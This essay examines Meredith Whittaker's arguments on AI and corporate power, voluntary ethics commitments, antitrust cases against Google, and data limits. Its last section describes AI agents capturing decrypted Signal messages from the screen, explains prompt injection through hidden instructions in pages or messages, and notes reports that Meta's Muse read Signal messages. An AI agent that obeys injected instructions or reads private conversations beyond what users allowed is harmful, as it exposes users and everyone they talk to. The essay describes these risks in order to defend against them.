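# Meredith Whittaker on AI regulation, antitrust and the limits of AI ethics

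## Who Whittaker is, and why she sees AI as a question of corporate power

Meredith Whittaker is president of the Signal Foundation, the US non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, and a long-standing critic of the hold that a few large technology companies have on artificial intelligence. She distrusts self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and no outside body can enforce them. She prefers structural remedies, which change who owns or controls a business, or how it earns its money, instead of policing single acts. Both opinions rest on her claim that today's AI grew out of the advertising-funded internet, and that the companies that won that market have carried their power over into AI.

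Whittaker worked at Google from 2006 to 2019, where she founded the company's Open Research group and co-founded M-Lab, a network that measures internet performance and publishes the results. Her doubts about AI began around 2013, when Google was retraining its engineers in machine learning. She told TIME that someone had asked her for money to build a system that would predict genocides, and she wondered how its makers would define genocide and what would happen if the system itself affected the outcome. She read up on the field and concluded that it depended on amounts of data and computing power that only the richest companies could afford. She then started the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, with the researcher Kate Crawford (sources differ on whether it began in 2016 or 2017). She helped lead staff protests at Google in 2018 and resigned the next year, accusing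 the company of retaliation, which Google denied.

From November 2021, Whittaker advised Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (the US agency for competition and consumer protection), on AI and corporate concentration. She moved to Signal in September 2022. Signal carries no advertising and keeps almost no data about its users, so she now runs a working exception to what she calls the surveillance business model, which makes money by collecting data about people at scale, mostly to sell targeted advertising. Her position also gives her an interest in attacking that model, because Signal's largest competitor, WhatsApp, belongs to Meta, which depends on advertising.

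### From advertising to AI

Whittaker's account starts with US policy in the 1990s. In a May 2024 speech accepting the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize, a German award, she blamed the Clinton administration for setting no limits on the data that private companies could gather about people and for endorsing advertising as the way to pay for the commercial internet. The AI Now Institute, introducing a conversation with her, also traced AI back through surveillance advertising to the privatization of the internet.

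Advertisers will pay more to reach people whom the seller can sort by habits, income or likely purchases. Every additional user, and every additional fact about a user, therefore makes the ad space more valuable, and a free service gains users fastest. To serve those users and to store and sort their data, the companies built data centers on a scale that hardly anyone else needed. Whittaker told the interviewer Fritz, in *Intelligence as Concentration of Power* (2024), that Google executives measured progress by size and liked to repeat that they served billions, not millions. In her view, the pursuit of scale came first, and the companies added AI to it from about 2012.

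The methods they added were old. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. Researchers had many of the main ideas by the late 1980s but found limited uses for them. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used graphics chips to train a neural network on more than a million labeled photographs, and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) argues that the decade's celebrated advances came from data and computing power that a handful of corporations controlled, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique, and that this gave those corporations a large say in what anyone could find out about AI. She told TIME that the winners of the surveillance business model could repackage their resources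 as "intelligence" and so "infiltrate any market they want".

A newcomer without such resources has to get them from a larger company. Whittaker told Fritz that a single training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that startups survive only if they tie themselves to a company such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or the chipmaker Nvidia. The first three are the main cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power. Her usual example is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which needed Microsoft's cloud to build its models. She overstated the tie when she called Microsoft OpenAI's parent company, since Microsoft was its largest investor and its supplier but did not own it. Her argument still holds if OpenAI only depended on Microsoft, because a supplier that is also an investor has plenty of influence without a controlling stake.

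### What "open" AI can and cannot share

David Gray Widder, Whittaker and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute examined whether giving AI models away reduces dependence on large firms, first in a 2023 working paper and then in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which *Nature* published in 2024. They argue that people have wrongly carried over their expectations of open-source software to AI. Someone who downloads an open-source program gets all of its code and can usually run it on a laptop. AI, they wrote in the working paper, depends on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023).

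A developer can release an "open-weight" model by publishing its weights, so that anyone with suitable machines can run and adapt it. The developer can also publish the code and the training data, though fewer now do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. The human labor of labeling examples and rating answers is harder to share, because a company can describe the work but a rival must pay for it again. Whittaker has cited an estimate that 100 million people have done work of this kind. Researchers build models in software frameworks, chiefly PyTorch and TensorFlow, which are free to use but began at Meta and Google. Widder and colleagues think these frameworks draw outside developers into those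 companies' ways of working. Computing power cannot be opened at all, because two people cannot use the same chip at the same moment and someone must pay for the electricity.

Widder and colleagues grant that openness benefits outsiders, who can inspect a model, reuse it and build on it, but they deny that this makes power less concentrated. Anyone who builds on a free model at scale still rents machines from the same suppliers, while the company that released it gains unpaid developers whose improvements fit its own products. Whittaker went further with Fritz, saying that transparency does little for people who have no power to act on what they see.

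The download figures only partly support this. Longpre and colleagues found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of open-model downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025, as individuals, volunteer communities and Chinese companies took their place. So openness did weaken the American incumbents' control over the supply of free models, which the *Nature* paper would not lead one to expect. But earlier work that Longpre and colleagues cite puts closed models at 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue. And while the average downloaded model grew to about 20 billion weights by 2025, the median stayed near 400 million, a size that runs on modest hardware. Most people working with open models use small ones, which Longpre and colleagues attribute to limited computing power.

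### How well the account fits the evidence

The link between advertising data and AI is the part of Whittaker's argument that has held up least well. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn largely by predicting text that companies have scraped from the web, such as books, reviews, encyclopedia entries and posts. An advertising profile, which records what one person clicked and bought, adds little to that. A company with no advertising business can collect most of the same text, which helps explain how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could become a leading AI company. Whittaker's own complaint to TIME is about the appropriation of this public text, which she describes as the unpaid work of hundreds of millions of people, and it doesn't depend on targeted advertising. Her 2021 essay holds up better when applied to the AI of the 2010s, because the systems that ranked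 posts, recommended videos and chose advertisements did rely on behavioral data.

Advertising also paid for Google's and Meta's data centers. But Amazon built its cloud business out of online retail and Microsoft built its own out of software, so Google is the only one of the three main cloud providers that closely fits this account. A comparison with Europe suggests that the policy decisions of the 1990s mattered, but does not prove it. The European Union has had data protection law since 1995 and has produced no company like Google. It also had less venture capital and a market divided by language, and Europeans still ended up using the same advertising-funded American services. Whittaker replies that Europe has never enforced its data protection law in a way that would end surveillance advertising.

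Evidence from inside the industry now directly challenges her claim that resources matter more than technique. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the recent growth in what models can do has been dominated by algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more ability out of the same amount of computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is old mathematics plus large machines.

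That is still a lot of computation. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice, and rents for two dollars an hour. Then 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about 140 million dollars, not counting the earlier experiments. Researchers find better methods through those experiments, which is why Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. So Whittaker was wrong about technique, at least for recent years, but her conclusion about power mostly holds, because the leading labs publish little about their best methods and few others can pay to rediscover them.

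The best Chinese open-weight models trail the leading American ones by only some months. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many developers. That figure probably overstates their wider use. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter for their own study but judged its users and selection of models too narrow, with a tilt toward models that are hard to reach by other routes. The exact share matters less here than who makes the models. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, sells advertising and runs a large cloud business, as Whittaker would predict. DeepSeek, however, came out of a hedge fund. One such case does not refute her account, but it shows that a newcomer can come close to the leading models without an advertising fortune or an American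 cloud provider behind it.

Her claim about dependence has the best support. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its main cloud suppliers, are also its competitors, investors and customers. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the company warned that they could put their own needs first and could learn about its business from its orders. Its compute commitments have grown since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the total from the amended filing of November 10, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. An amendment about a week earlier had put the total at $895.4 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion,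 Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Among the other commitments, Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) counts $213.8 billion that carries conditions or a right to terminate.

Yet the minimum payments to the three cloud providers equal only about 31 percent of that total. Anthropic has also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, and it is leasing its own data centers for $125.2 billion over five years. It has written software that moves its work among chips from four designers, so that it doesn't depend on any single supplier. It can do this because it has customers, and Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Whittaker's description of a tethered startup fits OpenAI in 2019 better than Anthropic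 now, which is large enough that its suppliers need its orders. But the market is still some way from open, because few challengers will be able to promise the required $900 billion.

Concentration in the industry varies by layer. Akimitsu measured each layer with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's market share, multiplied by 10,000, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

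| Layer | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The cloud market, whose providers Whittaker blames most, is only moderately concentrated by these numbers. The two lowest scores are somewhat doubtful. The one for models comes from OpenRouter, with the faults already mentioned. The one for cloud computing covers every customer who rents a server, while a lab that needs hundreds of thousands of chips has fewer sellers to choose from. The index also treats Anthropic as independent of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, although all three have invested in it. Even with generous corrections,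 the most concentrated markets are further up the supply chain, and the firms there have little to do with surveillance. TSMC makes chips to order, ASML builds the machines that print them, and Nvidia, which sells about 86 percent of AI accelerators, built its business on graphics cards for video games. A law ending targeted advertising would not change the market position of any of the three.

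## Can voluntary ethics principles restrain AI companies?

Technology companies were promising to limit their own use of AI well before any law required it. By June 2019, when Whittaker testified to the US House science committee, Google, Microsoft and IBM had all published ethical principles promising to treat people fairly and benefit society. Ben Green (2021), in the opening article of the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, cites a survey of 36 prominent sets of principles, two from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Critics called much of this ethics washing, the use of ethics principles, boards or research to deflect criticism and binding law.

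Whittaker welcomed voluntary ethics principles but thought they were not enough. In the part of her *Written Testimony* (2019) headed "Ethics Is Not Enough", she called it encouraging that the makers of such powerful technology recognized its possible harms and were moving to address them. According to the hearing record, she told the committee that principles were "a positive start". But she knew of none that a public body could enforce, and none that set clear consequences for a company that broke them. Outsiders could compare a company's decision with its principles after the fact, but they could not see how the company reached the decision and had no power to reverse it. She added that ethics programs might stall binding rules, because a company that admits to a problem can blunt criticism without giving up any control. She asked Congress to impose legal duties instead.

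Her point about enforcement needs a qualification, because US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating an order that grew out of such a case. But a regulator has to prove that the company broke its promise, which is hard to do when the promise is that an AI system will be "socially beneficial".

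The claim about stalling is harder to test, since bills fail for many reasons. The European Union passed a broad AI law in 2024, after companies and its own advisers had spent years writing principles. Not every company offered principles as a replacement for public oversight. At the same hearing, Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, asked for a government agency to test AI systems regularly and tell the public whom they were failing. However, none of Clark's spoken proposals carried a penalty, so a company could have welcomed all of them and still made every decision itself.

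### Google's principles in practice

Whittaker's example was Google. In June 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, the company published its AI Principles. They listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Less than two months later, *The Intercept* revealed that Google was secretly building a censored search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly. Human rights organizations condemned the project as a breach of the principles. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the plans were only exploratory, and the company never explained how the work fitted its promises. In July 2019, a few weeks after Whittaker's testimony, a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

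Whittaker concluded that the principles had done little to make Google reconsider, and credited organizing by its workers and public outcry instead. Work on Dragonfly began in 2017, before Google published the principles, but the company continued it afterward. The wording left room for this. A company could argue that the purpose of a censored search engine is to give people information and that censorship is merely the local condition for doing so, and Google alone decided whether that reading was acceptable.

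Google's AI Principles did help opponents of Dragonfly. In a letter that Gizmodo reproduced, Jack Poulson, a Google researcher who had resigned over the project, asked a Senate committee to find out how Google was meeting the privacy commitments in the principles. He couldn't have asked this if Google had made no such commitments. But he could raise the question in public only because someone had leaked the project, so the principles worked as a standard only with the help of people willing to risk their jobs.

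Google next sought outside advice on how to apply the principles, naming eight people to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google cancelled the council about a week after announcing it. Whittaker told colleagues that Google then ordered her to give up her work on AI ethics and at the AI Now Institute if she wanted to stay at the company. This allegation became part of the retaliation complaint, which Google denied. The protesters arguably removed an outside check on Google, but it would have been a weak one because the members could only give advice.

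In February 2025 Google deleted its list of applications it would not pursue, including the pledge on weapons. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that global competition over AI had grown and that democracies should lead AI development. The new text still promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. The deletion is the best evidence for Whittaker's argument, better than Dragonfly, because nobody disputes what the old text meant. Google withdrew a promise when it no longer suited the company, and nobody outside had a say. A legislature can also repeal a law, but it has to do so in public and answer to voters. However, the pledge stood for more than six years, and Google would have had little reason to delete it if it had no force. It probably did restrain the company for as long as keeping it required little sacrifice.

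### Who pays for AI ethics

Whittaker's criticism had sharpened by 2021, when she accused technology companies in *The Steep Cost of Capture* of funding and promoting "their weakest critics", often institutions devoted to "so-called AI ethics", which take the industry's present form for granted. She also objected to "bias bounties", which reward people for finding unfair results in an AI system. In her view, they present discrimination as an error in the code and let engineers decide what counts as bias, excluding people who study racial or economic power but have no training in computer science.

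In her testimony, Whittaker gave the example of an algorithm that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had used since 2013 to help decide whether to detain immigrants or release them on bond. The agency modified it several times to try to make its officers less punitive, but this did not solve the problem. In 2017 it changed the algorithm so that it never recommended release. The agency detained more than 43,000 immigrants with no criminal history that year, over three times as many as the year before. A bias bounty would not have helped, because the software was doing what the agency wanted.

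But some harms really are errors. Whittaker also described an Arkansas system that miscalculated how much home care chronically ill patients should get, leaving some without food or unable to turn over in bed, until Legal Aid of Arkansas brought a lawsuit and audited the system. At the same House hearing, the researcher Joy Buolamwini reported that an Amazon face-analysis product she tested had an error rate of 0 percent for white men and 31 percent for women of color. An Amazon vice president then publicly attacked the work. Amazon evidently did not consider such measurements harmless, so not all technical work on fairness is weak criticism.

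*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had received awards, grants or jobs from 14 large technology companies. Of these professors, 49 had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla could establish the funding of 33 of them. Nineteen of the 33, or 58 percent, had received research money directly from the companies, and 32 had some tie to them when graduate funding and past employment were included.

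Those high numbers don't show that companies single out ethics, because the share with direct support was also 58 percent among professors working on AI in general (48 of the 83 with known funding). The ethics figure excludes 16 researchers whose funding is unknown. If none of them had taken company money, the share would fall to 39 percent, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71 percent. A single paper was enough to put someone in the ethics group, and the grant could have come at any point in their career and paid for other work. The broader measure would count Whittaker as tied to the industry because she spent 13 years at Google.

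Abdalla and Abdalla argue from a comparison with tobacco companies and did not test whether funded researchers reach gentler conclusions. The tobacco companies' research council had spent more than $130 million by 1986 and refused to fund proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive. Historians know about those refusals because lawsuits forced the industry to release its internal papers. The evidence on technology companies is thinner, though it includes a leaked Google instruction telling its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. To show that companies choose their weakest critics, someone would need to know whom they turned down, not only how many people they funded.

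### The case for principles

Defenders of voluntary principles can point out that some have become law. Several US states now require the safety frameworks that leading AI companies first wrote voluntarily. In Europe, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, five years before the EU's AI law. But companies can weaken principles before they become law. The group spent months discussing "red lines", uses of AI that nobody should allow, and its industry members resisted the term. Legislators later had to restore the part that industry had least wanted by banning some uses.

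Companies have sometimes hired strong critics to work on ethics. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team and co-wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models that became one of the best-known criticisms of the technology. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for complying, and Google ended her employment, which it called a resignation and she called a firing. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later, after she had searched company emails for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. The company said she had broken its security rules. Their departures still support Whittaker's broader argument, since Google decided how much criticism it would tolerate from its own experts.

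Some philosophers and legal scholars complain instead that attacks on ethics washing have given ethics itself a bad name. Elettra Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, used "ethics bashing" for the habit of reducing moral philosophy to ethics boards and company codes. The human rights lawyer Philip Alston expressed a similar attitude when he joked at an AI Now conference in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti developed the argument in *Technology Ethics in Action*, where she says such critics make three mistakes. They set law against ethics, although people make moral judgments whenever they write or interpret a law. They confuse ethics with the self-interest of companies that use the word. And they contrast ethics with social justice, as if justice were not a moral idea.

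Bietti uses surveillance to show what moral reasoning can add. Someone who objects to surveillance because it leads to discrimination might accept it once the discrimination is gone, while someone who thinks covert monitoring denies people equal respect may want to ban it altogether. The two can agree that surveillance is wrong, but their objections call for different laws. Whittaker herself made a moral argument when she told the committee that even perfectly accurate AI raises questions of power and freedom when someone uses it to control vulnerable people.

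On policy, though, Bietti is close to Whittaker. She concludes that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong" and that morality requires effective laws and outside checks. She asks whether the decisions of company ethics boards can constrain a company in pursuit of profit, which is also Whittaker's test. Her objection barely applies to the 2019 testimony, where Whittaker called ethics insufficient, not worthless. It applies more to the 2021 phrase "so-called AI ethics", which makes it easy to dismiss a whole field because of who pays for part of it. Green offers a way past the disagreement by treating it as a dispute over who gets to define ethics, since nobody is arguing that companies should behave unethically.

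In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the Oxford philosopher Harcourt (2026) also thinks contempt for ethics washing is justified, but he warns against picturing AI as bad and people as innocent. He recalls a notice on a railway station's cash register that told staff to smile when giving change. He argues that a society that orders people to smile should not be surprised when it builds chatbots that pretend to care, and that consumers share the blame because they want such things. But the cashier presumably didn't write the notice. Harcourt's "we" includes both the manager who gives the order and the employee who has to smile, and Whittaker's argument is about the difference in power between them.

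### Do companies keep their promises?

The most detailed evidence concerns eight commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest with their co-authors.

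The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The averages for the separate commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
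| Testing models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates the industry's performance, because companies that make no audio or images passed most of that category automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent. There are two figures for the security of model weights because the paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. With either score, at least ten of the sixteen companies received zero.

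Some of the details fit Whittaker's suspicion that companies keep the promises that suit them. All sixteen reported what their models can do, which also serves as advertising. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given real authority to the teams that deal with misuse, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The lowest score, for protecting model weights, fits less well, because weights are among an AI company's most valuable possessions and it has every reason to guard them even without a promise. A company with good security may prefer not to describe it, and some of the signatories develop few models of their own.

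Wang and colleagues say they measured disclosure. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it didn't disclose what it did. High scores are just as hard to interpret, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even where the company's other conduct contradicted it. Some promises, such as "protecting children", were too vague to support a stricter test. Apple had only five months to act before the scoring period ended.

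The scores also don't show whether the promises changed how companies behaved. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while those that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Since both groups had more than 15 months to act, Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. To find out, researchers would have to compare each company's conduct before and after it signed, or compare the signers with similar companies that never signed. Nobody has published either comparison for these commitments.

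Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them and require companies to report publicly, perhaps after six months. Such reports would make a broken promise easier to detect, but they would not give anyone outside the company the power to overrule it, which is Whittaker's other demand.

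## Antitrust, limits on data, bans and worker power: her remedies and the objections

Most of the legal duties Whittaker proposed to Congress in June 2019 were about information. According to the hearing record, she asked lawmakers, on behalf of the AI Now Institute, to require an assessment of an AI system's effects before any company or public body acquired or used it. Technology companies would have to waive trade secrecy and other legal claims that kept outsiders from examining their products, and the public would learn which systems were used in decisions about consumers. She also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers and for employees who refuse work for reasons of conscience.

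A company could have obeyed all four rules without changing how it made money, but by 2023 Whittaker wanted that to change. She told The Wire, an Indian news site, that a European law against surveillance would mean "halting the AI rocket", and that breaking up the technology monopolies or separating their businesses by law would also do much to curb the harm. In 2024 she told Fritz that transparency without the power to act on it "is a flex". Her view of the problem had changed less than her remedies, since she had already told the committee in 2019 that a handful of companies controlled the industry and used secrecy to block independent tests. If that is right, an impact assessment may only inform people about a decision they can't change.

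### Breaking up the companies

Structural separation bars one firm from owning two layers of a market. Google, for example, owns a cloud business, the Gemini models that run on it, and products such as Search and Android that bring Gemini to billions of people. It therefore has a reason to save scarce chips for Gemini and to study a rival's orders, the conflict of interest that Anthropic described to its investors. If the law made the cloud business a separate company, its owners would no longer have that reason, and Gemini's developers would have to buy computing power like everyone else. Congress set a precedent in 1906, when it barred railroads from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because railroads that owned coal mines could deny rail cars to competing mines.

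Separation can also hurt the AI company it is meant to make independent. Google designs its chips and models together and pays for both with search advertising revenue. An independent Gemini company would have to raise that money from investors, while the cloud company would be as large as before. The US Justice Department ran into a similar problem in its search case against Google. In November 2024 it asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic, in which Google had invested, objected that a forced sale would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and compete, and the department dropped the demand in March 2025.

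Some supporters of break-ups admit that competition can make surveillance worse. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, writes that "competition is not always good", although the Open Markets Institute, where he works, filed briefs for the government in both of its cases against Google. He recalls that Google at first sold advertisements matched to search terms, and took up tracking after its 2004 stock-market listing, when investors wanted new sources of revenue. Several smaller companies competing for the same advertisers might track people more aggressively than one secure monopoly. The legal scholar Maurice Stucke made much the same argument in *Breaking Away* (2022). This is an objection to relying on antitrust alone, so it has less force against Whittaker, who also wants to outlaw the surveillance.

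People who worry about losing control of advanced AI fear that more competitors would mean a faster race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and finds that adding teams can raise the chance of disaster. Whittaker rejects the premise, and told The Wire that warnings of extinction draw regulators toward a far-off fantasy and away from monopoly and surveillance. But the argument also applies to ordinary harms, and she makes a version of it herself. In an interview for *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging* (Nolan, 2025), she blamed pressure from investors for "reckless deployments that bypass security teams". More rivals could add to that pressure. However, a few very rich companies are already racing, and separation would cut the subsidies from search and cloud computing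 that let some of them spend so much. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

US courts have so far refused to break up Google, even after finding that it broke the law. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. A year after that ruling, Mehta let Google keep its Chrome browser and go on paying for default placement, though no longer for exclusivity. Fortune (2025) reported that Google must share some of its search index and data on users' behavior with "qualified competitors", under remedies lasting six years. Google said it was concerned about its users' privacy. That concern suited Google's interests, but it had some basis, since the order helps competitors by giving more companies information about what people search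 for.

In the second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for the software that places advertisements on websites. On September 2, 2026, she declined to make Google sell either its ad exchange or the tool that publishers use to offer ad space. PPC Land (2026) describes her order as obligations that change how the auctions work without changing who owns them, so the order is not a structural remedy.

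Neither case is necessarily over. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department may still appeal Brinkema's refusal. Both sides have appealed in the search case and, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, asked the court to hear the appeals as early as December 9. The states want a ban on payments for default placement, while Google wants the monopoly finding thrown out, arguing in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". The Federal Trade Commission also lost its case against Meta in November 2025, so Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the federal record on breaking up large technology companies at 0-3, with trials of Amazon and Apple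 still ahead.

These defeats reflect existing law more than Whittaker's proposal. A judge has to fit the remedy to the illegal act, whereas Whittaker asked for a law that would require separation without a trial over each company's conduct. Even if the government had won the advertising case completely, Google would have kept its cloud, models and search engine together. The business the government wanted to split brought in only about 12 percent of the parent company's revenue at the time of the suit, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business* (2026). Mehta's reasoning is harder to reconcile with Whittaker's view. He held back partly because AI products had begun to compete with Google's search engine, while she sees AI as an extension of the incumbents' power. ChatGPT is evidence for both views, because it challenged Google while running on Microsoft's machines.

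### Limits on personal data

Whittaker told The Wire that a European ban on surveillance would halt AI by cutting off the flow of data and removing the "economic imperative" behind the technology. Speaking later to Fritz, she proposed enforcing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, strictly enough to end surveillance advertising. The GDPR already requires data minimization, which means collecting and keeping only the data needed for a stated purpose.

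However, the GDPR lets people consent to tracking. In 2023 the EU's highest court and its data protection authorities rejected Meta's main arguments for tracking Europeans without consent. Meta then asked users to accept tracking or pay for a version without ads, and its European revenue kept growing. Whittaker could fairly answer that people have little choice when their friends are all on one service. But then Europe needs a new law that forbids the practice, not just better enforcement of the GDPR.

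Her claim about the flow of data fits language models badly, because they learn mostly from public text. The GDPR does cover personal information in that text. Italy's data protection authority used the law to keep ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in 2023, until OpenAI gave people more information and a way to object to the use of their data. But in May 2025 a court in Cologne let Meta train its models on its users' public posts. The economic half of the claim is stronger for Google and Meta, whose advertising pays for their AI, than for Anthropic, which sells access to its models. Even for Google and Meta, "halting" is far too strong a word, because a European ban would affect only their European income and would probably just reduce what they could spend.

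Privacy rules can also help the largest companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tested this in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) by recording which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. These suppliers provide services such as advertising and audience measurement, often by collecting data about visitors. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They tended to drop small suppliers and keep big ones, so market concentration rose 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative share.

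The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising suppliers, the group that regulators watched most closely. Johnson and colleagues studied a law that made data collection riskier for everyone, and a large company can bear that risk more easily. Their result may not apply to a ban on surveillance advertising, which would hit Google's own business directly. It is still a good reason to doubt that partial limits on data will weaken the companies Whittaker worries about.

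### AI agents and private messages

Since 2025 her warnings about data have centered on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user across several apps. Agents depend on personal data much more than language model training does, because an agent can't arrange someone's week without seeing their messages and calendar. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that Microsoft's assistant would do people's Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wanted what. The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she said this would need her credit card, browser, home address, calendar and Signal messages, plus the ability to write to her siblings in her name. She said it would be "a kind of a backdoor" for Signal.

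Signal encrypts a message on the sender's phone and decrypts it on the recipient's, so nobody in between, including Signal, can read it. But the recipient's phone has to display readable text, and an agent built into the operating system can capture the screen and pass the text to a database or a remote server without breaking any encryption. Attackers may then try to reach the text through the agent by "prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in a web page or message so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

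On November 20, 2026, Signal began blocking such captures by default on Apple's iOS 27, and on Android wherever it can detect an assistant trying to read the screen. It had done the same in 2025 against Recall, a Microsoft feature that takes regular screenshots of a Windows computer. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, admits that an agent might still find messages in a device's files and that Signal can't yet offer the protection on Apple's computers. Users have to turn the block off to take their own screenshots. Whittaker also wants tools against agents from other companies, such as Meta's Muse, which can use accessibility settings to read other apps. Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to 'existential threat'*, mentions reports that Muse had been able to read Signal messages.

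Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy way to keep an app's data away from AI, including what is on the screen, in stored files and in notifications, without degrading the app. She also wants the companies to document what their agents collect and how they process it. Signal's engineers spent months investigating this for themselves, and the EFF, a digital rights organization, found that it could not explain the privacy practices clearly because the documentation was poor. Whittaker has asked for transparency before, but here she pairs it with a way to act on it. She does not accept "confidential computing", in which servers process data in a sealed environment that their operator is not supposed to be able to read, as a full answer, because the companies would still decide how much privacy to guarantee.

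The companies can answer that people should be free to let an assistant read their own messages. Meta told Nolan that its AI features run only when users choose them and that its assistant can't see messages unless someone sends them to it. Choice is a reasonable defense for a person's own calendar, but a weaker one for a conversation, where one participant's decision exposes what everybody else wrote. Whittaker's solution also has a drawback: it lets a developer overrule a user who wants help with their messages, perhaps because of poor eyesight. Developers can avoid most of that problem by setting a default that users can change, as Signal now does with its screenshot block.

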